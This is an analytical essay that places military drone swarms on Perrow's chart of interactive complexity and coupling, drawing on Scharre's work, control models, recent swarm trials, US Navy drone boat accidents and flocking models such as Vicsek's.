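# Drone swarms on Perrow's chart of interactive complexity and coupling

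## Perrow's chart and the question it puts to drone swarms

Normal accident theory is an account of why some technologies have serious accidents even when careful people build and run them. The Yale sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and published it as a book in 1984. Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1999) is the updated edition. He compares technologies on two properties. Interactive complexity is how much parts of a system can affect each other in ways its designers and operators did not plan or cannot see. Tight coupling is a lack of slack, so a change in one part quickly and directly affects another. Perrow placed about two dozen systems, from the post office to the nuclear power plant, on a chart with these properties as its axes.

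Drone swarms, which are groups of uncrewed vehicles that adjust their behavior to one another, have no place on that chart. Finding one for them has practical weight, because Perrow tied advice to position. Systems that rank high on both axes, and that could kill hundreds of people in one failure, should in his view undergo radical redesign, shrink, or close. (*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, a paper from a system safety group at MIT, calls that conclusion "overly pessimistic".)

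### Two kinds of accident

Parts eventually fail in every system, and Perrow counts designs, procedures, operators, supplies and the environment as parts, along with equipment. The consequences usually follow a path that somebody foresaw. If a crane's cable snaps while its load hangs over a boiler, the operator knows at once what will happen and why. Perrow calls this a component failure accident. In a system accident, which he also calls a normal accident, several failures interact in a way that nobody anticipated, and for some critical period the people in charge cannot understand what is happening.

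Three Mile Island is the standard example. Paul Scharre, a defense analyst at the Center for a New American Security, retells it from Perrow's book in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). A seal in the cooling system leaked, and the moisture got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but a valve on their line was closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. The reactor overheated and shut itself down. A relief valve then opened to let off pressure and stuck open, while its own indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the open one after two hours and twenty minutes. In the meantime they cut back the emergency water, as their training had taught them. Over half of the core melted. Perrow counts four failures in his encyclopedia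 article *Accidents, Normal*, three of which had happened before, and argues that the staff would have handled any one of them easily.

Perrow calls these accidents "normal" because they belong to the nature of the system, but he says they are rare. A normal accident, according to Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, happens where everyone tries very hard to play safe and the failures still combine. Chernobyl and Fukushima therefore do not qualify, since at Fukushima, for instance, the utility had ignored warnings about tsunamis. The Bhopal chemical leak and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger do not qualify either. Drone crashes, even a hundred of them, are therefore not evidence about the chart until somebody knows how the failures combined.

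### Fourteen signs

Perrow gives eight signs of complex interaction. The names and their opposites in this table come from *Accidents, Normal*.

| Sign of complex interaction | In plain words | Opposite, in a linear system |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Unrelated parts sit close enough to affect each other | Parts stand apart |
| Common-mode connections | Several parts depend on one thing, and all suffer when it fails | Each part has its own connection |
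| Interconnected subsystems | Trouble in one subsystem can travel into others | Subsystems stay separate |
| Limited substitutions | Other people, materials or equipment cannot easily step in | Easy replacement |
| Feedback loops | An effect comes back and alters its own cause | Few such loops |
| Multiple and interacting controls | One control changes several things, or controls affect each other | Each control does one job |
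| Indirect information | Operators infer the state of the system from instruments | Operators see it directly |
| Limited understanding | Nobody fully knows how the process works | People know the process well |

Proximity is the easiest of these to underrate. Perrow's example is the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which grazed a sunken wreck on the Mississippi. The gash happened to lie where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, grew thinner in the heat, leaked along a shaft into the engine room, evaporated there and exploded. No designer had linked the tank to the engine room, and the crew had no way to know that the two were now connected. On common-mode connections, Perrow cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who found that engineers often add backup components to guard against a shared failure and, by adding complexity, create new ones.

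Complexity in this sense has little to do with sophistication or size. Building F-16 fighters is very complicated work, but Perrow classes it as linear because each step leads to the next in ways the builders expect. Complexity is also a matter of degree. In any system, even a nuclear plant, most interactions are linear and only a few are complex. Even the most linear system has one unavoidable source of complex interactions, its environment, which acts on many parts at once.

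The six signs of tight coupling concern time and slack.

| Sign of tight coupling | In plain words | Opposite, in a loose system |
|---|---|---|
| No delays possible | The process will not wait while someone thinks | Work can pause |
| Invariant sequences | Steps must happen in one order | The order can change |
| Only one method | There is a single way to reach the goal | Other ways exist |
| Little slack | Any waste of supplies, equipment or staff is costly | Waste does little harm |
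| Buffers and backups designed in | Only safeguards that someone planned beforehand will help | People can improvise safeguards |
| Substitutions limited and designed in | Only planned replacements will work | Replacements turn up by luck |

Substitution appears in both lists, so the axes overlap a little. Perrow placed the systems on the chart by judgment and offers no formula for turning the fourteen signs into a position. Wolf and Berniker later found a way to measure both properties in chemical plants, and Perrow reports that their results supported the theory.

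### The four cells, and what the chart leaves out

Dams are linear and tight. When part of a dam fails, engineers understand what is happening but cannot isolate the failure, and it brings down other parts. Most manufacturing is linear and loose. Universities are complex and loose. Their parts interact in unexpected ways, which people there value, but a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can delay or reverse a bad decision. Nuclear plants are complex and tight, and Perrow expects system accidents in this cell. His advice on management also conflicts here, because tight coupling calls for central decisions and complexity calls for local ones.

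Two of the military entries are more useful than the rest for thinking about drones. Perrow puts "military adventures" among the complex and loose systems, next to universities. The label presumably covers expeditions and campaigns, in which plans go wrong in surprising ways but commanders can usually wait, reroute or send someone else. He puts military early warning, the radars and satellites that detect missile attacks, among the complex and tight systems. Scharre describes how, on September 26, 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles after its satellites picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to decide on a counterattack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a first strike with five missiles made no sense and reported a malfunction. A drone swarm resembles both entries, because it goes out on an expedition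 and relies on sensors and automatic responses.

Systems can move on the chart. Air traffic control moved toward the safer cells once separation rules and narrow flight lanes became feasible, and Perrow thinks almost all systems that began as complex and tightly coupled have moved out of that cell.

Perrow treats the harm an accident can do separately from the chart's two axes, as catastrophic potential, and his recommendations depend on it as much as on the chart. A university could have a system accident every term without killing anyone, while a dam can flood a valley through simple component failure. High potential doesn't make a catastrophe likely on a given day. The US government calculated after Bhopal that American plants had had 17 releases with similar potential in 20 years, but the other conditions for a catastrophe, such as wind, a nearby population and a lack of warning, had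 not come together. A swarm would therefore keep its place on the chart whether it carried cameras over open sea or explosives over a city, but the case for restraint would be much stronger with explosives over a city.

### Scharre's application to autonomous weapons

Scharre's 2016 report is about autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets on their own once someone has activated them. He wrote that they generally did not yet exist. The report centers on damage potential, the harm a weapon could do between the moment it starts to fail and the moment a person can correct it. Scharre compares two munitions that home in on enemy radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes toward a radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy, a loitering munition, searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same faulty target recognition, the Harpy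 would be far more likely to find a wrong target because it has longer to look.

Scharre argues that, in Perrow's terms, a person who must approve each attack is a buffer. Approval loosens the coupling by separating one engagement from the next, as a circuit breaker interrupts trading on a stock exchange. Without that person, one error can repeat until the ammunition runs out.

His military evidence is the Patriot, an American air defense system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the first case, the Patriot's software misidentified a British Tornado as an incoming missile, the electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft did not work, and the operator trusted the machine and approved the shot. In the second, a Patriot battery falsely detected a ballistic missile, probably because of interference between radars. The operator brought the battery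 to "ready" without realizing, or remembering, that in its current mode this was effectively an order to fire. The missile hit a US Navy F/A-18, for reasons that Army investigators never established. These were two of only 11 Patriot engagements in the campaign, but 60 batteries were operating while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the chance of an error in any one encounter was tiny. Scharre argues that such small risks add up. Over millions of encounters, a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 risk of firing on its own side could produce hundreds of such incidents.

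Scharre uses the theory more loosely than Perrow does. His examples of accidents in complex systems include Challenger and Fukushima, which Perrow excludes. The Tornado case is doubtful on the same grounds, since nobody had fixed the identification system even though training exercises had repeatedly shown that it performed badly. The loss of the F/A-18 fits Perrow's definition much better.

Scharre's most relevant point for drones is that a software flaw in one weapon is probably present in every other weapon of that type, so a whole fleet can fail in the same way at the same time. Soldiers make mistakes too, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake across a battlefield. The fleet-wide failure is an example of common-mode failure, the second sign in Perrow's first list, on a very large scale. But a hundred identical missiles that never exchange a message have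 the same problem. A swarm differs from them because its members also act on each other.

### What makes a group of drones a swarm

Numbers alone do not make a swarm. In *Unleash the Swarm*, Scharre (2015) writes, "A deluge is not a swarm," and compares the difference to that between a wolf pack and a group of wolves. The elements of a swarm coordinate and adapt their movements so that a coherent whole emerges. In a salvo, many missiles or drones set off together, but each flies its own course, and if one goes down, the others carry on as before. A drone light show looks more like a swarm because the aircraft move in formation, but each follows a path written before takeoff.

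Kallenborn, an analyst of drone weapons, offers a test that is easier to apply. Drones belong to one swarm if they have the same objective and autonomously share information that affects their actions, even if they are miles apart. An article in the defense magazine War on the Rocks uses a stricter definition. Under that definition, 500 drones flying scripted formations under one operator would not be a true swarm, because a true swarm adapts in real time with no central controller or leader drone. Another article in the magazine counts centralized control as one of several ways to command a swarm. The wider definition is better for Perrow's purposes, because requiring decentralized control would decide in advance several of the questions that the fourteen signs are used to examine.

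### Three places on the chart

Swarms could be placed in the same cell as nuclear plants. Drones that respond to their neighbors form feedback loops, because when one drone turns, the next adjusts, and that adjustment affects the first. They know their surroundings only indirectly, through sensors and radio messages, and their shared software is a common-mode connection. In a 2016 report, Scharre lists swarms among the sources of emergent behavior, a pattern of the whole group that is not written into any single drone, and links such behavior to surprises. The argument for tight coupling is that drones can react to each other much faster than a supervisor can follow, so the supervisor cannot act as a buffer. But speed alone does not establish tight coupling, which also depends on slack and substitutes, and a swarm may have plenty of both.

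People who stress this slack would put swarms near the universities and military adventures on the chart, as complex but loosely coupled. Scharre's 2015 article describes swarms as "self-healing" networks that keep up surveillance or communications over an area. *Drone Swarms*, in Mobility Engineering, suggests that every member can take on a leadership role, so the enemy finds no single drone whose loss would stop the rest. Perrow himself provides the theory for this view. In a 2012 essay, he argued that a network of modules can be as complex as an integrated plant and still be safer, because a failure in one module does not cascade through the others. He was also reassured that when many computers failed over the date change in 2000, the failures stayed isolated. The argument depends on what a failed drone does. If it falls out of the sky, the others can close the gap. If it stays in the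 group and sends false positions to its neighbors, the messages that coordinate the swarm will spread the failure, and the drones are no longer modules in Perrow's sense.

A third view is that drone swarms are not complex in Perrow's sense. Scharre thinks the most important difference between robot swarms and ant colonies is that people design the robots and direct them to a specific task. If engineers choose every rule, a swarm of a thousand drones might be like the F-16 factory, intricate but still linear. Scharre's 2016 report partly supports this, noting that complex autonomous systems are not necessarily unpredictable and may behave safely under most conditions. But it adds that nobody can confirm their behavior under all conditions, and since Perrow expects complex interactions to be few in any system, a long run of ordinary flights is weak evidence that a swarm has none. Engineers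 write the rules for each drone, but the group's behavior also depends on wind, terrain and an enemy. Defenders of predictable design can answer that air traffic control became more linear because people imposed spacing and lanes on it, and that drones will keep to a lane more reliably than pilots do.

Each view tends to be based on a particular kind of swarm. The wider definition of a swarm includes both groups controlled by one computer and groups with no central control, and these could score quite differently on Perrow's signs.

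## How military drone swarms have been controlled in trials and in war

Orders and errors can reach a drone in a swarm along the same path, so the way people control the swarm bears on both of Perrow's axes. *Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) describes four models of control, from most to least centralized.

### Four ways for a task to reach a drone

Under centralized control, every drone reports its position and what it sees to a single planner, which could be a computer on the ground. In an attack on several trucks on a valley road, the planner combines the reports, decides which drone should attack which truck, and sends each drone its order. If a truck drives off, a drone has to report it and wait for a new order. Scharre thinks this model can produce a good plan quickly, but it needs high bandwidth, and a detailed plan can be brittle on a battlefield that changes fast. The planner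 is also what Perrow calls a common-mode connection, because all the drones lose their source of orders at once if it fails or an enemy jams it.

Hierarchical control puts squad controllers between the planner and the drones. The planner gives the northern half of the road to one squad and the southern half to another. Each squad's controller then picks trucks for its own few drones and can react to changes in its half without going through the planner. If one controller fails, the other squad keeps operating. But dividing the road adds a new way to fail, because both squads could attack a truck that crosses the boundary, or neither could if each controller treats it as the other's target.

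In coordination by consensus, the drones decide among themselves which trucks to attack, by voting or by auction. In a vote, each drone proposes a truck to attack first, and all of them adopt the most popular proposal. In an auction, each drone bids on the trucks and the best bid wins. Suppose there are trucks at kilometers 0 and 5 of the road and drones above kilometers 3 and 8, and each drone bids its distance. The drone at kilometer 3 wins the truck at kilometer 5 with the lowest bid, 2 km. The other drone must then fly 8 km to the remaining truck, for a total of 10 km. A planner that compared both pairings would swap the targets, and each drone would fly 3 km. Extra rounds of bidding can find the better pairing, but they take time and messages. If one drone doesn't receive the message that the other has won a truck, both may attack the same one.

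Scharre suggests this model for swarms whose drones have only low-bandwidth links to each other. Bates and Quick (2025) go further in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet*, arguing that a real swarm has to work roughly this way. The drones would regularly synchronize a shared picture of the situation and decide the next step together, much as the computers in a large data center do, so that the group keeps working when some drones or links fail.

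Under emergent coordination, each drone acts on what it observes, following rules that engineers load before launch, such as "fly toward trucks" and "leave a truck alone if another drone is circling it." Individual drones receive no orders, but a commander can still influence the swarm by changing what attracts or repels them. Herd animals coordinate this way by watching each other, and termites do it by altering their surroundings, a method biologists call stigmergy. The drones send no messages that an enemy could jam. Scharre cautions that people may be unable to predict the drones' specific actions, and that the swarm may need several attempts to converge on a good solution.

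The control model affects which of Perrow's signs a swarm shows. Central control concentrates the risk in the planner but gives the drones few ways to affect each other directly, so an engineer investigating a failure knows where to start. Emergent coordination removes the planner but creates many feedback loops among the drones.

Scharre expects militaries to mix the control models. Neighboring drones might coordinate emergently while a central program moves whole squads and people decide the strategy. A swarm might also change models in flight, using a central planner while it has enough bandwidth and deciding locally when it doesn't. This protects the swarm against jamming, but it adds another of Perrow's signs of interactive complexity, multiple and interacting controls. During the switch, some drones may still follow the planner while others have lost contact and started an auction.

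The number of operators does not determine the model. One person can give a swarm a detailed plan, or order it to "find enemy targets" and let the drones divide the work by any of the four methods. Classifying a real swarm therefore requires finding out how the operator's order becomes tasks for individual drones.

### Trials in the air

In 2015, when Scharre wrote, the Naval Postgraduate School in California was preparing a dogfight between two swarms of 50 aircraft. The trials that militaries and companies made public in 2025 and 2026 were smaller.

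A demonstration by Auterion, an American maker of drone software, on a farm in Maryland shows most clearly how tasks reached the drones. According to the Russian-language outlet RTVI's 2026 summary of a Bloomberg report, five small quadcopters took off and formed a V. The operator pointed out a tank about 200 meters away and assigned each drone a separate part of it. The drones then flew to the tank on their own and struck its side one after another, carrying chalk instead of explosives.

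Control was centralized, with a person as the planner. The drones autonomously held on to a target and corrected their own flight toward it. They may have exchanged some data to keep the V or to strike in order, but no drone had to choose a task for itself or another. Such a group is nearly linear on Perrow's chart, because if one drone had failed on the way, only one part of the tank would have gone unmarked.

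Auterion also takes part in Swarm Forge, a Pentagon program begun in 2026 in which soldiers and companies test autonomous systems together. *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) reports a record 133 submissions for the program's second event, scheduled for June 22 to 26 at Camp Blanding, Florida. The organizers chose 25 companies, some to demonstrate and others only to observe, and said that people would oversee the operations. RTVI reports 27 companies, and says that in earlier tests at a Florida National Guard base, Auterion's drones destroyed three inflatable tanks in a coordinated attack. The inflatable tanks could not drive away or jam radios, and the coordination may have come from an operator who assigned the targets, as in Maryland.

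Dstl, the UK defence ministry's science laboratory, announced in September 2026 that the British Army had completed eight weeks of experiments with a test bed of eight drones. Field trials had begun in May. BlueBear, which belongs to the Swedish company Saab, and a group led by Applied Intuition supplied competing systems. Dstl describes the method as "collective control." In the same announcement, an Army brigadier, Kieran Sheldon, defined true swarms as groups of robots that people command as collaborative groups. His definition suggests that an operator gives orders to the group, but it doesn't specify whether a planner, an auction or a set of local rules then divides the work. Dstl mentions no failures, but that is weak evidence that none occurred, because it delivered the project and was announcing its success.

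Sweden and Saab had shown a similar arrangement earlier. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a video of ten quadcopters flying in formation above snowy forests and sending pictures to operators on the ground. A Saab spokesperson said that a single operator could assign tasks to one or more swarms, for instance with a mobile phone. The drones in a swarm carry different sensors, payloads and communication equipment, which helps the group do varied work but limits substitution, because a drone with a camera cannot fully replace the one with the best radio. Gosselin-Malo adds that the small drones in most swarms can fly for only about 30 minutes. This is a sign of tight coupling, since the group cannot wait long in the air while people work out what has gone wrong.

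According to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*, the French company Thales intends its SwarmMaster system, which entered flight trials in 2026, to let drones work together under the control of a single operator.

The US Army's demonstration in Germany used the most drones of these trials, but there is the least information about how they worked together. On November 12, 2026, at the Grafenwoehr training area, a robot vehicle called R3NEGADE drove out of a shipping container about six meters long and launched 18 drones. A cargo drone had already dropped smoke on the target. TV Azteca's *Drones kamikaze* says the swarm then attacked autonomously, with no soldier beside the drones to operate them. Soldiers of the 173rd Airborne Brigade made a separate strike with a drone that a pilot steered through its camera.

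*Mieści się w kontenerze i wypuszcza rój dronów* (Chip.pl, 2026) points out that the Army has not explained how the launch system worked, so outsiders cannot tell whether the drones cooperated during the attack or carried out tasks prepared beforehand. The Army has also not given details about resistance to jamming or about moving targets. If the tasks were prepared before launch, the 18 drones were a salvo, not a swarm. In either case, all of them depended on one vehicle, and none would have flown if it had broken down inside its container.

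Some product names also include "swarm" without showing whether the drones cooperate. GSMinfo's *Армія США показала робота, який виїжджає з контейнера й запускає рій* mentions that the US Army tried an "Autonomous Swarm Mothership", a drone that releases smaller drones in flight, at Fort Bragg in September 2026. Releasing the drones together doesn't show that they respond to each other afterwards.

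### Ukraine and China

In January 2025 the head of Brave1, a Ukrainian government hub for defense technology, named drone swarms as a top priority for the year. Gosselin-Malo quotes her as writing that Ukrainian units were already moving beyond one operator per drone and looking to transition to swarms.

Evidence from combat comes mainly from a manufacturer. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, says that drones running its software have made about 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, and that hundreds of strikes used automatic target recognition. Even if both figures are right, they don't count swarm attacks, because a single drone that locks on to a vehicle and steers itself through the last part of its flight has made an autonomous strike. Meier also says that a person currently confirms any target the software selects, although a system could do without that step. That confirmation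 acts as the kind of buffer that Scharre described for autonomous weapons. An operator can probably confirm targets properly for five drones but would have trouble doing so for 500.

The material on China concerns research more than trials. Bates and Quick see emerging work there on distributed control of vehicles over wireless links, and Chip.pl mentions HG-STR, a Chinese algorithm meant to let drones interpret a situation jointly when communication is poor. Such an algorithm could fit the consensus model, but neither source describes a military flight that used one.

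### The drone boat failures off California

Failures are much better documented for boats than for aircraft, because reporters obtained videos and spoke to people inside the programs. The US Navy wants boats that can move in swarms without human command. Its 2025 tests were part of the push behind Replicator, a Pentagon program to acquire thousands of drones quickly. Some companies built the boats, and others supplied much of the software that steered them. For example, BlackSea Technologies made a 16-foot boat called the GARC, which the Navy tested with rival control software from L3Harris and Anduril.

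Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces a passage from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* about an accident on June 23, 2025, when towboats were pulling several GARC drone boats out of the Channel Islands Harbor in California. The crews had put the drones' engines in neutral and switched off their autonomy mode, which was to stay off until the boats were well out at sea. But the autonomy mode came on in one GARC with L3Harris software, and the boat lurched forward. In that mode it had to stay 80 meters away from every other object, but it was still tied to its towboat. The towboat's captain had no way to take control of the drone, which sped up, slowed down and swerved back and forth across his bow until the towboat capsized and threw him into the water. The drone then turned back toward him at speed, for reasons that remain unclear. Another captain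 steered his vessel between them, and a third towboat picked the man up. The accident lasted three minutes, and he escaped serious injury.

Investigators found that an operator on the dock had mistakenly sent a message that removed the safety lock on autonomy mode. A Navy spokesperson had earlier told DefenseScoop only that the unmanned vessel received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on" (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). L3Harris said the operator was not its employee.

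The boat may have worked as its builders intended. Keeping 80 meters from everything is a sensible rule in open water, but it becomes dangerous when the boat is tied to something it must avoid. If the tow rope was shorter than 80 meters, which seems likely, the drone could never satisfy the rule, and that might explain the swerving. The failure came from the interaction of a human slip, a software rule and a tow rope, while the people nearby could neither understand the boat nor stop it. This comes close to Perrow's system accident, but it was not an accident of swarming, since no other drone contributed to it.

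The organizers added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently. In Perrow's terms, these are designed-in buffers against the particular sequence of events in this accident.

The other well-documented failure came in July. One drone boat stalled during a test, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another ran into its starboard side, jumped over its foredeck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos and published the story on August 20, 2025. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) used the footage to identify the stalled boat as apparently a Corsair, built by the Texas company Saronic, and the moving one as apparently a GARC. The moving boat hit a wave just before the impact and seemed to continue on its course afterward.

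Software trouble left one boat adrift, and the other did not avoid it. Any designer would expect a drone boat to meet a stopped vessel at sea, so on the public evidence this looks like a component failure accident with two failed parts. But if the moving boat relied on radio reports from the Corsair to locate it, a fault in one boat would have kept the other from locating it, and the accident would be a small example of failure spreading through a group. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the moving boat relied on those reports.

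Reuters gives a less specific cause for both accidents. A person with direct knowledge, who asked for anonymity, blamed a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the autonomy software from outside suppliers. Perrow would also look at the connection between two companies' products, since each company may understand its own product without anyone understanding how the two work together. After the July collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million, according to two people familiar with the matter. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment on the accidents.

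In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported trouble with Lattice, Anduril's control software. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes the article. Personnel worked overnight until 9 a.m. to tow drone boats that relied on Lattice back to shore. In a routine report afterwards, four sailors accused the company's representatives of misguiding the military and warned of an "extreme risk to force" unless somebody corrected the software configuration at once. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. The sailors' demand suggests that they saw a problem in the software the boats shared, which would be a common-mode failure. Anduril acknowledged test failures in Lattice and in two of its aircraft, and called them an unavoidable part of development (DroneXL, 2025).

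In the summer of 2025, according to Manson, the people behind Replicator were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an unmanned boat, let alone expecting it to coordinate with others. A year later, three Corsairs struck a submarine and ship maintenance facility at the Bandar Abbas naval base in Iran in the first American use of sea drones in combat, according to a Central Command announcement quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026). Central Command did not claim that the boats cooperated, and its description would fit three boats steering independently to the same port equally well.

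### Whether most "swarms" are one operator with many drones

Bates and Quick wrote in August 2025 that they had seen no evidence of true swarming anywhere. They argue that products sold as swarms are either many drones operated by one person or a group that follows a leader. They draw on interviews with at least a hundred specialists, but they also have a commercial interest. Bates runs a startup that licenses the kind of distributed software they want the Pentagon to buy, and Quick's consulting firm works in the same field. All 25 Army officers and civilian officials they interviewed blamed limited bandwidth for the lack of a reliable shared picture at the front. Bates and Quick respond that more bandwidth would only give the drones better access to a picture on a remote server.

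Industry sources also describe swarms in terms of how many drones one operator can control. Swarm Defense (2026), a Detroit company that grew out of a light show business, says that its software lets one operator control thousands of drones without collisions. That claim, made in a sales announcement, is about keeping aircraft apart. Shephard Media's *The new generation of defence companies emerging from the US UAV boom* uses "swarm systems" to mean systems that let a sole operator manage several drones at once. The Pentagon's $1.1 billion Drone Dominance Program, in which Swarm Defense competes, will require each operator to control more than one drone in its later phases. A company could meet that requirement with drones that do not respond to each other.

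The table sorts the trials and combat uses by what is publicly known of their control.

| Control model | Case | Drones | Who or what assigned tasks | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | Auterion demonstration, Maryland (Bloomberg report, 2026) | 5 | Operator gave each drone a part of the tank | Nothing on public record |
| Operator above the group, division of work undisclosed | Sweden and Saab, January 2025 | 10 | One operator, for one or more swarms | Nothing on public record |
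| Operator above the group, division of work undisclosed | British Army trials, from May 2026 | 8 | "Collective control" | Nothing on public record |
| Undisclosed | Auterion test on inflatable tanks, Florida | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Nothing on public record |
| Undisclosed | US Army, Grafenwoehr, November 2026 | 18 | Undisclosed | Nothing on public record |
| No sign of cooperation | Navy test, June 2025 | 1 boat of several | Autonomy software, after an operator's mistaken message | Towboat capsized |
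| No sign of cooperation | Navy test, July 2025 | 2 boats | Undisclosed | One stalled, the other hit it |
| No sign of cooperation | Navy exercise with Lattice, reported November 2025 | Several boats | Lattice software | Crews towed boats ashore overnight |
| No sign of cooperation | Bandar Abbas, July 2026 | 3 boats | Undisclosed | Nothing on public record |

None of these accounts describes drones that vote, bid for targets or coordinate purely by watching each other. Those that explain the operator's role all describe a single operator. Bates and Quick are therefore right about how most recent "swarms" look from the outside, and they are also right about how the Maryland demonstration worked internally. Their claim that nothing more exists goes further than the evidence, because the British and Swedish systems could run auctions among the drones without a public announcement mentioning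 it. The British trials also came after Bates and Quick had published.

To find out whether the drones divide the work among themselves, testers could cut the radio link to the operator and the ground station in mid-flight and then remove one drone from the group. If another drone took over its task, the drones would be dividing the work, and a wrong message from one could cause others to make mistakes. If none did, that would suggest a group of separate drones under one person's orders. None of the accounts of the British, Swedish and German flights reports such a test.

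## How simple rules in each drone produce group behavior

The best-documented swarm whose drones adjust to each other came from a university team in Budapest. In 2018 the team published outdoor flights of 30 quadcopters that stayed together, turned together and kept clear of each other without a leader or central planner. The drones followed rules taken from computer models of animal flocks. Those models show where a swarm's feedback loops come from and when the loops produce behavior nobody wanted.

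### Three rules for a flock

Craig Reynolds, a computer graphics researcher, published the rules in 1987. Under separation, each simulated animal moves away from neighbors that are too close. Under alignment, it matches the speed and direction of its neighbors. Under cohesion, it moves toward the others when it drifts too far away. Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues (2018) report that hundreds of later models of animals, crowds and cells build on these rules. Their paper, *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments*, describes the Budapest flights.

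A flock forms because each animal reacts to its neighbors while they react to it. No rule refers to the flock as a whole. Suppose two drones fly north side by side and a gust turns one 20 degrees to the east. If each drone then takes the average of both headings, both will fly 10 degrees east of north. With ten drones in range of each other, all ten would end up 2 degrees off course. Alignment reduces the error of the drone that the gust hit but spreads it to the others, and nothing in the rule turns the group back north.

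### The Vicsek model

In 1995 the physicist Tamás Vicsek, who later took part in the Budapest flights, reduced flocking to alignment alone. Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, simulated points that move at the same speed on a flat square. At each step, every point takes the average heading of all points within a radius r, including itself, and adds a random error:

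θᵢ(t + 1) = ⟨θ(t)⟩ᵣ + Δθ

Here θᵢ is the heading of point i, ⟨θ(t)⟩ᵣ is the average heading within the radius, and Δθ is a random angle between −η/2 and +η/2. The number η sets the amount of noise, which for a real drone would include wind, sensor errors and anything else that makes it miss its intended heading. When η reaches 2π, a full circle, the headings are completely random.

The average has to treat headings as directions rather than plain numbers. Three drones flying at 350, 10 and 30 degrees are all going roughly north, but the plain average of the three numbers is 130 degrees, which is southeast. Vicsek and colleagues average the sines and cosines of the headings and convert the result back into an angle, which gives 10 degrees. *Comment on "Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles"* points out that if two points in the model head in exactly opposite directions,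 both averages are zero and the formula has no answer. One fix it suggests is to let each point keep its old heading. Exact cancellation should be rare among drones, but when two headings are almost opposite, a tiny error determines whether both drones turn left or right.

To measure how well the group moves together, Vicsek and colleagues add up all the velocities as arrows, take the length of the sum, and divide it by the number of points times their speed:

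vₐ = |Σ vᵢ| / (N × v)

If four drones all fly north, this order parameter is 1. If three fly north and one flies south, the summed arrow is as long as two single ones, so the order parameter is 0.5. In a large group with random headings, it is close to 0. It is also 0 for drones spaced evenly around a circle and flying around it in the same direction, because their headings cancel out. An operator who watched only this number could not tell whether the drones were circling or flying in random directions.

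The table shows three of the published simulations, each with 300 points. Lengths are in units of the radius r, and the number of neighbors is an average for points spread evenly over the square.

| Side of the square | Neighbors in range | Noise η | What the group does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | About 38 | 0.1 (errors up to 3 degrees) | All points move in the same direction |
| 7 | About 19 | 2.0 (errors up to 57 degrees) | Points move randomly, with some correlation |
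| 25 | About 1.5 | 0.1 (errors up to 3 degrees) | Separate groups form, each with its own direction |

All three rows use the same rule. Greater density and lower noise favor order. Sensing range works much like density because both determine how many neighbors a point can follow, and that number grows with the square of the range. If jamming halved the range of a swarm's radios, each drone would have a quarter as many neighbors, as if an enemy had shot down three quarters of the swarm.

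Physicists disagree about how the order disappears as noise increases. Vicsek and colleagues found that it fades continuously to zero at a critical noise level. According to *Transient phases in the Vicsek model of flocking* (2018), later work showed that the change is abrupt, like the change between a gas and a liquid. *Phase transitions in swarming systems* (2009) supports a continuous change with simulations of up to 131,044 particles moving at low speed. Yan (2024), in *Mechanism of the Nonequilibrium Phase Transition in Self-Propelled Particles with Alignment*, still treats the question as open.

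Whether order fades gradually or collapses abruptly would matter to the operator of a very large swarm. If it fades gradually, ragged flying is a warning. If the transition is abrupt, the swarm can stay orderly past the noise level at which order stops being stable, then lose it all at once. It may recover only after the noise has fallen well below the level at which it broke up. In a group of a few dozen drones the two cases probably look alike, because small numbers blur any transition. The critical noise level also depends on the group's density and size, so a level that is safe for one swarm may be unsafe for a larger one.

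### Circling and break-up on a phase diagram

A phase diagram of water shows whether it is ice, liquid or steam at a given temperature and pressure. Researchers draw similar diagrams of swarm behavior, with settings such as the number of robots on the axes. *Indirect Swarm Control* (Vega, Mattson and colleagues, 2023) presents one for a rule even simpler than Vicsek's. Each robot moves at constant speed and has a sensor that detects whether any other robot is in a cone in front of it. The robot turns one way if it detects another and the other way, at the same rate, if it doesn't.

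In simulation, this rule produced six group behaviors: a stable circle, a pulsing circle, a rough ellipse, a circle that kept collapsing and re-forming, a disorganized crowd, and several separate groups. Vega and colleagues changed only the number of robots, their speed and turning rate, and the range and width of the sensor cone.

For the circle, they also derived a formula. If each robot's cone is 360/N degrees wide, where N is the number of robots, and the robots can turn tightly enough, then a circle that has already formed will hold, with the radius

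R = γ / (2 sin(π/N))

where γ is the range of the sensor. With a range of 3 m, nine robots with 40-degree cones hold a circle of radius 4.4 m, and 30 robots with 12-degree cones hold one of 14.4 m. An engineer can use the formula in reverse and choose robots to fit a circle of the desired size.

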